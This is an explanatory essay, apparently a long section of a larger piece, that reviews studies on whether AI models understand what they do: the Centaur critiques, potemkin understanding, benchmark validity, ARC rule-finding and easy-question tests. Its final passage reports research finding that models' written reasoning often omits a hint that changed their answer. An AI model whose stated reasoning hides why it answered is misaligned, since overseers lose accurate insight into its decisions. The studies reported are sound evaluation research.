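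The Centaur paper describes turning the model into a theory of cognition as the next step, and leaves most of the study of its internal workings for later. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* says the researchers took Centaur's performance to reflect "a genuine understanding of human decision-making", but the paper's claims are about predicting and simulating behaviour. It does not claim that Centaur understands the instructions it reads.

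### The changed-instruction test

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur responds to the task or only to regularities in people's answers. They took the four tasks on which it had the largest lead over the cognitive models and changed the transcripts in three ways:

- **Instruction free.** They removed the instructions but kept the record of each trial.
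- **Misleading instruction.** They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J after every pair of opening angle brackets, whatever else the text said.
- **Context free.** They removed everything except the participant's sequence of key presses.

Live Science gives the misleading instruction as "Please choose option A" and reports that Centaur went on choosing the correct answers. The paper used different wording and measured how much probability Centaur gave to the keys that the original participants had pressed, whether or not those choices were correct. A model that obeyed the paper's instruction to choose J would have scored very poorly whenever a participant pressed a different key.

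Centaur still predicted participants' choices better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks when it was given no instructions or misleading ones. It outperformed them on two of the four when it was given only the key presses. Its predictions were significantly worse in every case than with the original text. Liu and Ding report differences in log-likelihood and significance tests, but not accuracies. They conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial cues, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers.

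However, the cognitive models were easy to beat on these tasks. Oh and Gobet list the scores from the original study, along with the score for random guessing:

| Task | Guessing | Cognitive model | Llama | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding which trees to plant | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Multitask reinforcement learning | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Judgment from several cues | 2.20 | 1.92 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
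| Slot machines with related payoffs | 3.40 | 2.76 | 2.45 | 1.83 |

Llama beat the cognitive model on all four tasks without any training on Psych-101. On the tree-planting task, the cognitive model did worse than a model that gave each key a 50% chance every time would have done. Comparing Centaur with Llama is more informative than comparing it with the cognitive model. Without proper instructions, Centaur still beat Llama on two of the four tasks.

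### Predicting a person or doing the task

With the original instructions, a model that works out what the task requires can make the same predictions as one that has only learned which answers people usually give. Given the order to output J, the first model should switch to J, while the second should make much the same predictions as before. Centaur's predictions largely stayed the same, so its good score on the original text is not evidence that it was following the instructions.

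But Centaur may have been right to carry on, because its task is to predict what the person in the transcript will do next. In the tree-planting task, that person presses I on some trials and J on others, despite the new instruction. A psychologist who read the transcript would soon stop expecting J every time. Centaur failed to follow the instruction, but it is less clear that it failed to predict the person's choices.

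A fairer test would use only the first choice of a session, before anything in the transcript contradicts the instruction to press J. It would also need new participants who had received that instruction, since none of the original ones had. If they pressed J and Centaur did not predict it, Centaur would have failed as a model of people too.

The instruction-free condition is also ambiguous. A typical line in the tree-planting transcript describes a tree and records that the participant pressed J and got 0 points, when accepting the tree would have earned 50. Anyone could work out the task from a few such lines. Liu and Ding added the misleading order because they recognised this problem.

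### Which parts of the transcript matter

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025), Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu found that Centaur could beat cognitive models even when the prompt left out the task. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when Xie and Zhu removed the earlier choices. They argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices. Such patterns are shortcuts, like those found in abstract puzzles.

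Each of these critiques covered only a few tasks. Oh and Gobet ran a wider test on 27 experiments, using eight of their smaller models rather than Centaur itself. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived each change to the transcript:

R = (guessing score − score on changed text) / (guessing score − score on original text)

If guessing scores 0.69, the original text 0.44 and the changed text 0.48, then R is 0.21 / 0.25, or 0.84. This was also the average R after removing the instructions. Replacing the details of each trial as well, with vague phrases such as "some points", lowered R to −0.12. With only the earlier choices and a minimal list of the allowed keys, R was −0.26.

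These results support Liu and Ding's claim that the instructions matter little, but contradict the stronger claim that earlier choices are enough. The results probably exaggerate how much the details matter. A model that merely lacked information could give every option the same probability and score exactly 0. A negative score means the models were confidently wrong, perhaps in part because the vague wording was unlike anything in their training.

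A second test avoids that problem because it changes only the order of earlier trials. In a task where people pick the odd one out of three unrelated objects, the order of trials carries no information, and shuffling them barely affected the predictions. Shuffling did affect the predictions in another task, where each offer depended on the participant's previous answer. The models therefore seem to use more than a habit of repeating or alternating answers. They may neglect the instructions because the rest of the transcript usually made the task clear during training.

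### Replies and other criticism

Binz and colleagues did not answer Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's test before its article appeared. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that the test does not refute the broader research programme, since it covered only four tasks and Centaur still did best with the original text. But he thinks it shifts the burden of proof. Liu and Ding also say their results do not invalidate the general approach.

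Other critics object that predicting a person's next choice is too easy when the model is shown all of that person's earlier choices. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had Centaur continue from its own choices instead. In a task where the better option changes partway through, Centaur never adapted in some runs. They report similar trouble in the slot-machine task where Binz and colleagues had found human-like scores. The two findings are compatible, because a model can earn a human-like total through a different pattern of choices. On a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data, a model made for the task did better than Centaur.

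Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that nothing in Centaur imposes the basic limits of a human mind. Critics quoted by O'Grady (2025), in a news report for Science, point out that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman speed. It predicts people well on ordinary memory tests, so only a test that goes beyond the normal range of human performance would expose these faults. Bowers and colleagues add that even a model without such faults might predict behavior successfully without explaining it.

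However, prediction can help researchers find explanations. In an example from Binz and colleagues, people chose between two products rated by four experts of differing reliability. The team began with a simple rule that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. They then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted well and the rule had not. In these, people had sided with a more reliable expert even though the other product had more positive ratings. A revised rule, in which people weigh both considerations, fitted the data as well as Centaur did and is easy to understand.

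Oh and Gobet recommend this kind of use. They treat such models as estimates of how much of people's behaviour can be predicted, which shows theorists how much their own theories still miss. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) goes further and uses Centaur in place of human participants. AI agents designed experiments, ran them on Centaur and developed theories from the results, some of which also held for people. Centaur doesn't need to understand the tasks to be useful in these ways.

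### Could fine-tuning have hidden an ability?

Centaur's defenders could appeal to the distinction between performance and competence. During training, the text after the opening brackets was always a key that some participant had pressed. That could have taught Centaur to predict a participant's key press there whatever the instructions said, even if Llama could follow them. Llama's parameters are intact underneath the adapters, and Centaur did about as well as Llama on standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, so fine-tuning evidently did not destroy its general abilities.

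Liu and Ding gave the changed transcripts only to Centaur, so their experiment cannot settle the matter. If Llama followed the instruction to output J and Centaur did not, that would be good evidence for the defence. But Llama might well fail too, because Centaur was built on the version of Llama that had not been further trained to follow instructions. Even a successful defence would only show something about Llama. Centaur is supposed to be a model of people, who usually change what they do when an experimenter changes the instructions.

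Training Centaur to follow instructions might also make it worse at predicting people's choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found that such training makes models behave less like people. In the choice between a gamble and a sure 3 points, an assistant should recommend whichever suits the user's goal, while a model of people should give some probability to both.

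## Defining a concept and then using it

Centaur could often predict people's choices without following the instructions it had read. Models can also explain a rule correctly and then break it. GPT-4o clearly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but when asked to write in it, used words that did not rhyme. It then seemed to recognise that they did not. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a general worry about giving models exams designed for people.

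### Why a short exam can be enough for people

Someone who understands haiku can define the form, write one on any subject and recognise those written by others. An examiner can't check all of this, but doesn't need to, because human misunderstandings follow familiar patterns. For example, a student who thinks the three lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make the same mistake in every poem.

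Mancoridis and colleagues turn this into a formal condition. Let X be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function f that assigns 1 to every string it treats as valid and 0 to every other. One interpretation, written f*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold, and F_l is the set that LLMs might hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings that separates f* from every other human interpretation:

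if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

To simplify, suppose people could misunderstand the haiku in only two ways, shown in the second and third rows of this table. The last row is an interpretation that no person would hold.

| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 5-7-5 poem that mentions a colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (f*) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The lines must have 5, 8 and 5 syllables | 0 | 1 | 0 |
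| Any three-line poem counts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, except that poems mentioning colours never count | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone set by itself, because both human misunderstandings accept it and the correct interpretation rejects it. Passing this exam shows that a person understands the concept. Their interpretation must be in one of the first three rows, and rejecting the poem rules out the second and third, leaving only the correct one.

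With an LLM, the first step may fail. A model with the interpretation in the last row would pass the same exam and then reject a good haiku about a red leaf. Mancoridis and colleagues call an item like that haiku a potemkin, after the facades of Potemkin villages, and say such a model has potemkin understanding. If F_l equals F_h, no LLM can have that interpretation, and the proof works for models as well as people.

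A model could err in ways that no person would, and the exam would still be valid as long as a keystone question caught each of those errors. The paper's abstract says that human benchmarks are valid for LLMs only if the models' misunderstandings mirror ours, which is a stronger claim than the formal result supports. The proof also depends on the examiner knowing the human misunderstandings. If a teacher overlooks a common one, the exam will be faulty even for people.

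### From definitions to use

The researchers chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. Seven LLMs, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined each one. The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves and judged 94.2% of them correct. They used a correct definition as the keystone, assuming that anyone who can clearly define a haiku understands haikus.

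The models then had to use the concepts in three ways. In classification, they decided whether an example was an instance of the concept. Some of the poems came from competitions held after the models' training had ended, economics PhD students wrote the game-theory examples, and the examples of biases came from 40 Reddit posts that psychologists had labelled. In generation, the models produced an instance that met given constraints, such as a game with a certain number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (ones where no player could do better without another doing worse). In editing, they changed an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one.

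The published failure rates, which count only concepts that a model had defined correctly, are 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The classification rate is on a different scale from the other two. Someone who guesses on a yes-or-no task will be wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the share of wrong classifications to make 1 mean "no better than guessing". A rate of 0.55 therefore means that 27.5% of the classifications were wrong. The other two rates are not doubled, so 40% of those answers were wrong. There is a case for the doubling, since if a model either knew the answer or guessed, 0.55 would be the share of examples on which it guessed. But it makes classification look like the models' worst task when it had the lowest error rate.

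Undoing the scaling and averaging over the seven models gives these shares of wrong answers:

| Domain | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were better at recognising examples in game theory than in any other domain, but worse at building them. If they simply lacked the concepts, they should have done badly on both tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed all its game-theory generation tasks. Building a table of payoffs to a numerical specification is laborious, and a student who understands Pareto optimality might well fail at it without scrap paper. One constraint, read literally, was impossible to meet because it called for a symmetric game in which no number appears twice, and in a symmetric game every payoff available to one player is also available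 to the other. This constraint can have affected at most seven of the 224 generated answers.

The pattern was reversed for biases, where the models wrote good examples but often disagreed with the labels on the Reddit posts. Each label was the majority view of three psychologists on whether a stranger's post showed a bias such as naive cynicism, so some of the 35% may be reasonable disagreement. Four of the literary techniques (the haiku, the Shakespearean sonnet, slant rhyme and the anapest) depend on sound, which a model trained on text learns about only indirectly. A person can miscount the syllables in a line and still know what a haiku is, but under the formalism any wrong verdict counts as a misunderstanding of the concept.

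The argument also depends on people being largely free of such gaps, but the researchers ran no human baseline to check. They say their view that people would not fail this way is a qualitative judgment, and they support it with model errors they chose because people would not typically make them. Teachers have long assumed that students do have such gaps. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, quote the education writers Wiggins and McTighe, who want teachers to distinguish understanding from knowing "the right answer when prompted".

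If many students who can define the sunk cost fallacy would fail to spot it in a Reddit post, then the definition is not a keystone, because giving it correctly doesn't show that a person understands the concept. The models' failures would then be ordinary gaps in understanding, like the students'. The experiment would still usefully show that a correct definition is a poor guide to whether a model can apply a concept, but it would no longer show that exams that work for people fail for models.

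Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and simulated longer exams that required correct classifications as well as a definition. Models that passed did only modestly better on further questions. But the researchers credited a model with understanding only if it got all ten further questions right, and a model that is right 95% of the time would do that in about 60% of attempts.

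The models are old too. All seven date from 2024 or early 2025, so their failure rates say little about current systems.

### Checking a model against itself

In another experiment, the team had nine models produce five true and five false instances of each concept, then asked each model, in a separate query, whether its own output was an instance. This required neither an answer key nor assumptions about people, because the test was whether a model contradicted itself. A model that offers a slant rhyme and then denies that it is one has done so, regardless of which answer is correct.

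The average incoherence score was 0.22. This score is also doubled, so the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. Overall scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04, slightly worse than if it had judged its own examples at random. Two models trained to reason at length before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were the most consistent.

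A system can be consistent and still misunderstand a concept. Someone who firmly believes that haikus have a 5-8-5 syllable pattern would never contradict himself. A contradiction also doesn't always mean that the concept is confused. GPT-4o seemed to notice that its ABAB lines did not rhyme, which counts against it here, but a poet who writes a bad line and then sees that it is bad understands rhyme. Failing to produce something and later judging the attempt correctly may show only that producing is harder than judging.

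The team also built an automated test from MMLU questions. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write five more questions about the same concept and answer them. It also had to write versions of its answers with a subtle error. The same model then graded both the original and altered answers, and each grade that differed from the expected one counted as a failure. In one case, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins, wrote a new question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, and correctly answered "third cousins". It then graded that answer as incorrect.

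The failure rate was 31% of grades, or 0.62 after doubling. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound. When the model rejects an answer, it misunderstood either when it answered, if the answer was wrong, or when it graded, if the answer was right. The test misses wrong answers that get a passing grade, so the true rate should be higher.

That reasoning holds only if every mistake comes from misunderstanding the concept. A careless slip would also count as a mistake, as would failing to spot an error that the model had deliberately made subtle. The grader also had to reject any answer whose reasoning was not completely correct, so it might reject a correct final answer for a minor flaw.

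A further reason for doubt is that the incoherence test and the automated test rank the models differently, though the rankings should be similar if both tests measure how well a model understands concepts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the second-worst incoherence score but the best result on the automated test, while o3-mini was the most coherent model but did worse than average on the automated test. Across all nine models, the rank correlation is about −0.4. Nine models are too few to establish a real negative relationship, but the tests fail the check for convergent validity.

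### Random questions instead of assumptions about people

Leyton-Brown and Shoham define understanding without referring to how people misunderstand. They are among those who judge understanding by outputs alone, and they cite the pragmatist philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that a concept's meaning lies entirely in its practical effects.

Their definition begins with a scope, because nobody simply understands; people understand arithmetic, or magnetism, or Buddhism. A scope consists of a set of questions and a probability distribution over them, which reflects how common or important each question is. A scoring function gives every answer a mark between 0 and 1. Answers that score 0 are "ridiculous". A system understands the scope if it meets two conditions:

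- its average score, over questions drawn from the distribution, is at least a passing grade, such as 0.7;
- the probability that it gives a ridiculous answer is at most some tiny threshold.

"I don't know" is always a possible answer, and its score depends on the question. It would score close to 0 for "What is 1 + 1?" but very well for "Does P equal NP?", an open problem in computer science. The definition therefore covers part of epistemic competence, which the potemkin formalism leaves out because an interpretation must assign 0 or 1 to everything. The definition is also less strict about errors. Leyton-Brown and Shoham point out that we credit people with understanding despite an occasional lapse, whereas in the potemkin formalism a single wrong verdict makes f different from f*.

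By this standard, the seven models' 72.5% on classification would just clear a passing grade of 0.7, but their 60% on generation and editing would fall short. Whether they met the second condition would depend on which errors counted as ridiculous. In 2024, Leyton-Brown and Shoham thought that LLMs failed in every nontrivial domain, largely because they gave ridiculous answers.

Since nobody can ask every question in a scope, they rely on random sampling. Suppose a system's true error rate is p. The chance that it answers n independently drawn questions without an error is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a perfect result:

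p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Questions answered without an error | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Getting 300 answers right in a row puts a system's error rate below about 1%, but after 30 it could still be almost 10%. The same calculation applies to ridiculous answers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham need the rate of ridiculous answers to be below about 0.05% to be confident that a system could usually get through 100 questions without giving one, and a perfect result on 1,000 questions is not enough to show that. They estimate that having people assess 10,000 answers at $10 each would cost six figures, and the developer would have to pay again after each retraining.

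The guarantee covers only the distribution the tester drew the questions from. If one haiku in a thousand mentioned a colour, a model with the strange interpretation in the last row of the table would probably pass a test of 300 poems, and its true error rate would be below 1%. It would still fail completely for a user who wanted haikus about autumn leaves. Mancoridis and colleagues also accept this point. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample from the same source, but people usually want to know how it will do elsewhere.

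Leyton-Brown and Shoham propose reducing the number of questions by giving credit for explanations. For example, a scope might be half multiplication and half literature. If a model states its procedure for multiplying, and the procedure is sound, the tester can ask only about literature from then on. Each literature question tightens the estimate of the average score as much as four questions from the full scope would.

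This works only if the model uses the procedure it states, and uses it every time. Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge both assumptions and call the second even more optimistic than the first. The potemkin experiment gives a reason to reject them, because a definition is a kind of stated procedure, and models that gave correct definitions often failed to apply them. The assumptions are safer when the explanation is a computer program, one of the forms Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest, because a tester can run the program on new questions without trusting the model to follow it.

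### Do the same questions go together for models and people?

Nobody can list everything in F_h or F_l, but researchers can look for signs that people and models differ, such as finding different questions hard. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, 2026) tested versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 on the 2026 exams that Spain uses to select trainee specialists in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The best result was 94.8% correct on 839 questions.

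The share of human candidates who got a question right correlated at only 0.40 with the share of 12 model configurations that did. García-Hidalgo's simulation predicted a correlation of 0.63 if people and models had differed only in overall ability, with the models uniformly stronger. When the models erred, they chose the most popular human wrong answer about as often as its plausibility would predict, so there was no sign that they shared the candidates' particular misconceptions. The evidence is limited because all 12 configurations answered four-fifths of the questions correctly, which leaves few errors to compare, and each configuration took the exams only once. García-Hidalgo concludes that a model's score is not equivalent to a person's as evidence of competence, but does not claim that the exams are invalid for people.

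Another sign is how questions group together. People who do well on one question tend to do well on certain others, and psychologists use factor analysis to find a few underlying variables, called latent factors, that explain this pattern. *Position* (2025), which urges researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests, argues that scores lose their intended meaning if the questions do not group the same way for AI systems.

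Personality and attitude questionnaires often don't measure the same things in LLMs as in people. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared the answers of people and three LLMs to two personality questionnaires and found that the questionnaires did not validly measure similar traits in the models. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) covers 37 models and four questionnaires about work. On average, 67% of the pairs of scales meant to measure different things were indistinguishable in the models' answers, compared with 33% in people's. However, these questionnaires test attitudes and traits, and a model without a stable personality might still understand game theory.

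Studies of ability compare models with each other. They often use item response theory, which estimates an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question. In a common version,

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. Versions with several dimensions let a question depend on more than one ability.

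In September 2026, the research institute Ai2 released *BenchMIRT*, which applies multidimensional item response theory to the results of 100 LLMs on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The analysis used no information about what each benchmark was for. It found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identifies as safety and general reasoning. Most benchmarks lined up with their stated purpose, but some did not. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias that researchers usually count as a safety benchmark, followed reasoning much more closely than safety. One BBQ question, about a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber, tests for age prejudice but also requires the model to keep track of who is who.

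WMDP is a benchmark of dangerous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Its safety score counts both refusing to supply the knowledge and being unable to supply it as the desired response. Models that reasoned better therefore tended to score worse, and a model could look safe because it lacked the knowledge. Ai2 regards these benchmarks as mixtures of several signals, but not as necessarily flawed.

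The number and meaning of the dimensions vary with the choice of benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found three main factors in the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) also reports three factors, from 5,055 models and 858 questions, and names them quantitative reasoning, procedural commonsense and resistance to misconceptions. But the questions most closely tied to each factor came mainly from a single benchmark. Such a factor might represent an ability, or only the quirks of one benchmark, like those that Olmo 3 seemed to learn from MuSR.

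Model size further complicates the comparison with people. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* shows that the main factor in models' scores can largely reflect how many parameters they have. Larger models do better on almost everything, so unrelated benchmarks seem to measure the same ability. Human test-takers have no equivalent of a parameter count, and psychologists' methods don't account for one. When the thesis separated size from ability, the main factor disappeared and the estimated abilities better predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks.

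These studies all describe how test-takers differ from one another. They do not show what any one test-taker believes about a concept, so they cannot establish whether F_l equals F_h. Even if people and models showed identical factors, a particular model might still interpret the haiku bizarrely. The weak correlation on the Spanish exams is more direct evidence that human and model errors differ, because it compares people and models on the same questions.

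### Easy questions, many times over

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, tests for errors that people would find absurd. It has 544 elementary prompts, most with images. In one, the model must list the colours of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants.

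Researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested 18 models. The best five answered 96 to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. On a stricter measure, which requires a model to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants, those five averaged 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this measure, with 92.4%.

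Some of that drop is inevitable. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get four answers in a row right with probability 0.97⁴, or about 0.89, which is close to 85.8%. That comparison is fair only if the stricter measure counts four answers, and it must count more. A model that answers 96% of 544 prompts correctly gets about 22 wrong. Even if each error fell in a different family, only 22 of the 136 families would contain a mistake, and the model would score 84%. The lowest of the five scored 80.5%, and rounding in the 96% does not explain the difference.

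Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, describes the rule as getting all four variants right across repeated attempts. With four attempts at each variant, that makes 16 answers. If errors were independent, the chance of getting all 16 right would be 0.97¹⁶, or about 0.61. The models did far better than that. If Rojas's description is right, their errors were concentrated in a minority of families, as one would expect if each model had particular weaknesses. None of the five models failed a whole family every time, though, so these weaknesses were not complete inabilities.

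The results overstate how often these models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries and that failure would look absurd. In Leyton-Brown and Shoham's terms, the scope is a set of questions chosen because they had produced absurd-looking failures.

Most of the errors also had little to do with concepts. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. A model that miscounts the coffee mugs in a photograph may understand counting but fail to see one of the mugs. A tester could check by describing the same scene in words and asking the question again.

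## Abstract puzzles: the right answer and the rule behind it

Researchers have made this comparison between words and pictures with grid puzzles, which a model can receive as an image or as rows of numbers. The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to test for humanlike reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle gives a few before-and-after pairs of coloured grids, all changed by the same rule. The solver must work out that rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules use simple notions such as objects, counting and containment.

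After the 2024 ARC competition, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 solved 88% of a set of 100 puzzles, and Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough". In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked whether models solve such puzzles by finding the intended rules. They used ConceptARC, an easier set of 160 puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "above and below". Each puzzle has three test grids. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports early ConceptARC scores of 91% for people and 25% for GPT-4.

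### One puzzle, four rules

The team tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. For each of the 480 test grids, a model had to return both an output grid and the rule it had used, in words. Human participants in an earlier study had done the same, working from pictures. In one puzzle, the demonstrations show several coloured objects, and the top and bottom ones disappear. The solvers gave these rules, shortened here:

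| Solver | Stated rule | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A human participant | Remove the top object and the bottom object | Intended |
| Claude | Remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions | Intended |
| Gemini | Sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two | Correct but unintended |
| o3 | Remove every shape of the smallest size | Wrong |

The models worked from text in which each colour is a number from 0 to 9. Gemini used this arbitrary numbering to break ties. Gemini's rule fits all the demonstrations by coincidence, but it produced the wrong output for the test grid. The graders marked o3's rule wrong because it does not fit all the demonstrations.

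One team member graded each rule and another reviewed the grade. When four members independently graded the same 192 rules, their average kappa was 0.70, so they mostly agreed, but a fair number of grades depended on judgment.

### Accuracy and rules, in text and in images

The next table covers all 480 test grids. The models used medium reasoning effort and could run Python code. The figures for intended rules in text combine the published breakdowns for correct and incorrect grids.

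| Model | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People got 73% of the grids right on their first attempt. Counting only first attempts probably explains why this is lower than the earlier 91%. Given the puzzles as text, o3 did slightly better than people, but its accuracy was 18 percentage points higher than the rate at which it found the intended rule. For Gemini, the gap was 14 points. Claude's accuracy was no higher than the rate at which it found the intended rule, because it often stated the rule and then got the grid wrong.

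Beger and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, which covers only correct grids. About 27% of o3's and Gemini's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. The human figure rises to 9% if we exclude the 19% of people's rules that were missing or too unclear to grade. A bigger problem with the comparison is that people saw pictures, so they could not have exploited the colour numbers. They might take the same shortcuts if they had to work from rows of digits, but nobody has tested this.

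The models were also less accurate when they stated an unintended rule. Based on the published breakdowns, o3 got the grid right about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule and about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. Gemini's figures were 95% and 54%.

With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid, so accuracy understated how often they had found the rule. Many of the failures came from misreading the grid. The graders found perceptual errors, such as the wrong grid size or a misplaced object, in 49% of o3's image answers and 77% of Gemini's. Access to Python raised o3's image accuracy from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because o3 could run image-processing code. Even with text, some failures had little to do with reasoning. Without Python, Claude scored 60.2% on text under the official rules but 72.5% when the team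 accepted correct grids in the wrong format.

### A stated rule is only a hypothesis

A model's own statement of the rule is the weakest of four kinds of evidence about how it reached an answer. A written solution gives a reader more to check. Changing the puzzle can rule out a candidate rule regardless of the model's statement. Intervening on the model's internal activity can, at best, show how it computed the answer.

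The stated rules in this study are still better evidence than the keywords that models gave for their news ratings, because a grader can apply a rule to the test grid and check whether it produces the model's output. It did in more than 90% of the cases the team examined, including many where the output was wrong. But several rules can produce the same grid, and a model could have made up a rule to fit a grid it had found another way. The rules also varied between attempts. When the team ran each model three times on 48 test grids, overall accuracy was stable, but the rule got the same grade all three times in only about 55% of cases.

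In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) made the stated rule easier to check by asking models to write it as a Python program. The name refers to the potemkin study, which found that models could define a concept and then fail to apply it. Besides writing the program, a model had to judge whether five pairs of grids followed the rule, make a new pair that did, repair one that didn't, and find a possible input for a given output. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced the right output grid for 63 to 89% of 400 ARC puzzles, but passed all five tests on only 21 to 58%.

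Part of that drop occurs because five tests give a model more chances to fail than one. But the tests also revealed differences between models that the output grids alone did not show. Kimi K2.5 produced fewer correct grids than MiniMax M2.5 (63% versus 73%) but passed all five tests almost twice as often (39% versus 21%). No people took the five tests, so it is unclear how far short of a perfect result a person who had solved a puzzle would fall.

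The paper also reports that models' answers often conflict with their own correct rules. When a model's program was correct but its answer on another test was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. This is weak evidence, because a wrong answer can hardly agree with a correct program. A follow-up with GPT-5.4 is better evidence. The researchers took 20 puzzles on which it had passed all five tests and repeated the tests ten times with new grids. Its programs kept working, but it failed at least one of the other tests in about 30% of the rounds. Each test was a separate query, so GPT-5.4 had to work out the rule again without seeing its program, and it evidently did not always succeed.

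On tasks other than puzzles, too, a model can succeed without a good explanation, or the reverse. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had LLMs do two engineering tasks and explain their choices. An explanation counted as grounded if the cause it gave matched the measured changes. In compiler optimisation (choosing settings that make a program run faster), the models' success rate was 31 percentage points higher than their rate of grounded explanations. When they tuned the settings for training a machine-learning model, it was 30 points lower. The 95% confidence interval for this 61-point swing runs from 33 to 91 points. Chacón Sartori connects the reversal to how much of each process the model could observe, but with only one task of each kind, any other difference between them could be responsible. Still, the study shows that we can't reliably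 infer success from a fluent explanation, or a true explanation from success.

### Written reasoning and records of searches

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A reader can look for the step where a solution went wrong, or notice that the conclusion does not follow from the steps. If the solution is a mathematical proof, a computer can check every step. This can show that the argument is valid, but not that the model found the answer that way.

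In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. They slipped hints about the answer into questions and looked at cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. In the rest, someone reading the reasoning would have gotten the wrong idea of why the model chose its answer.

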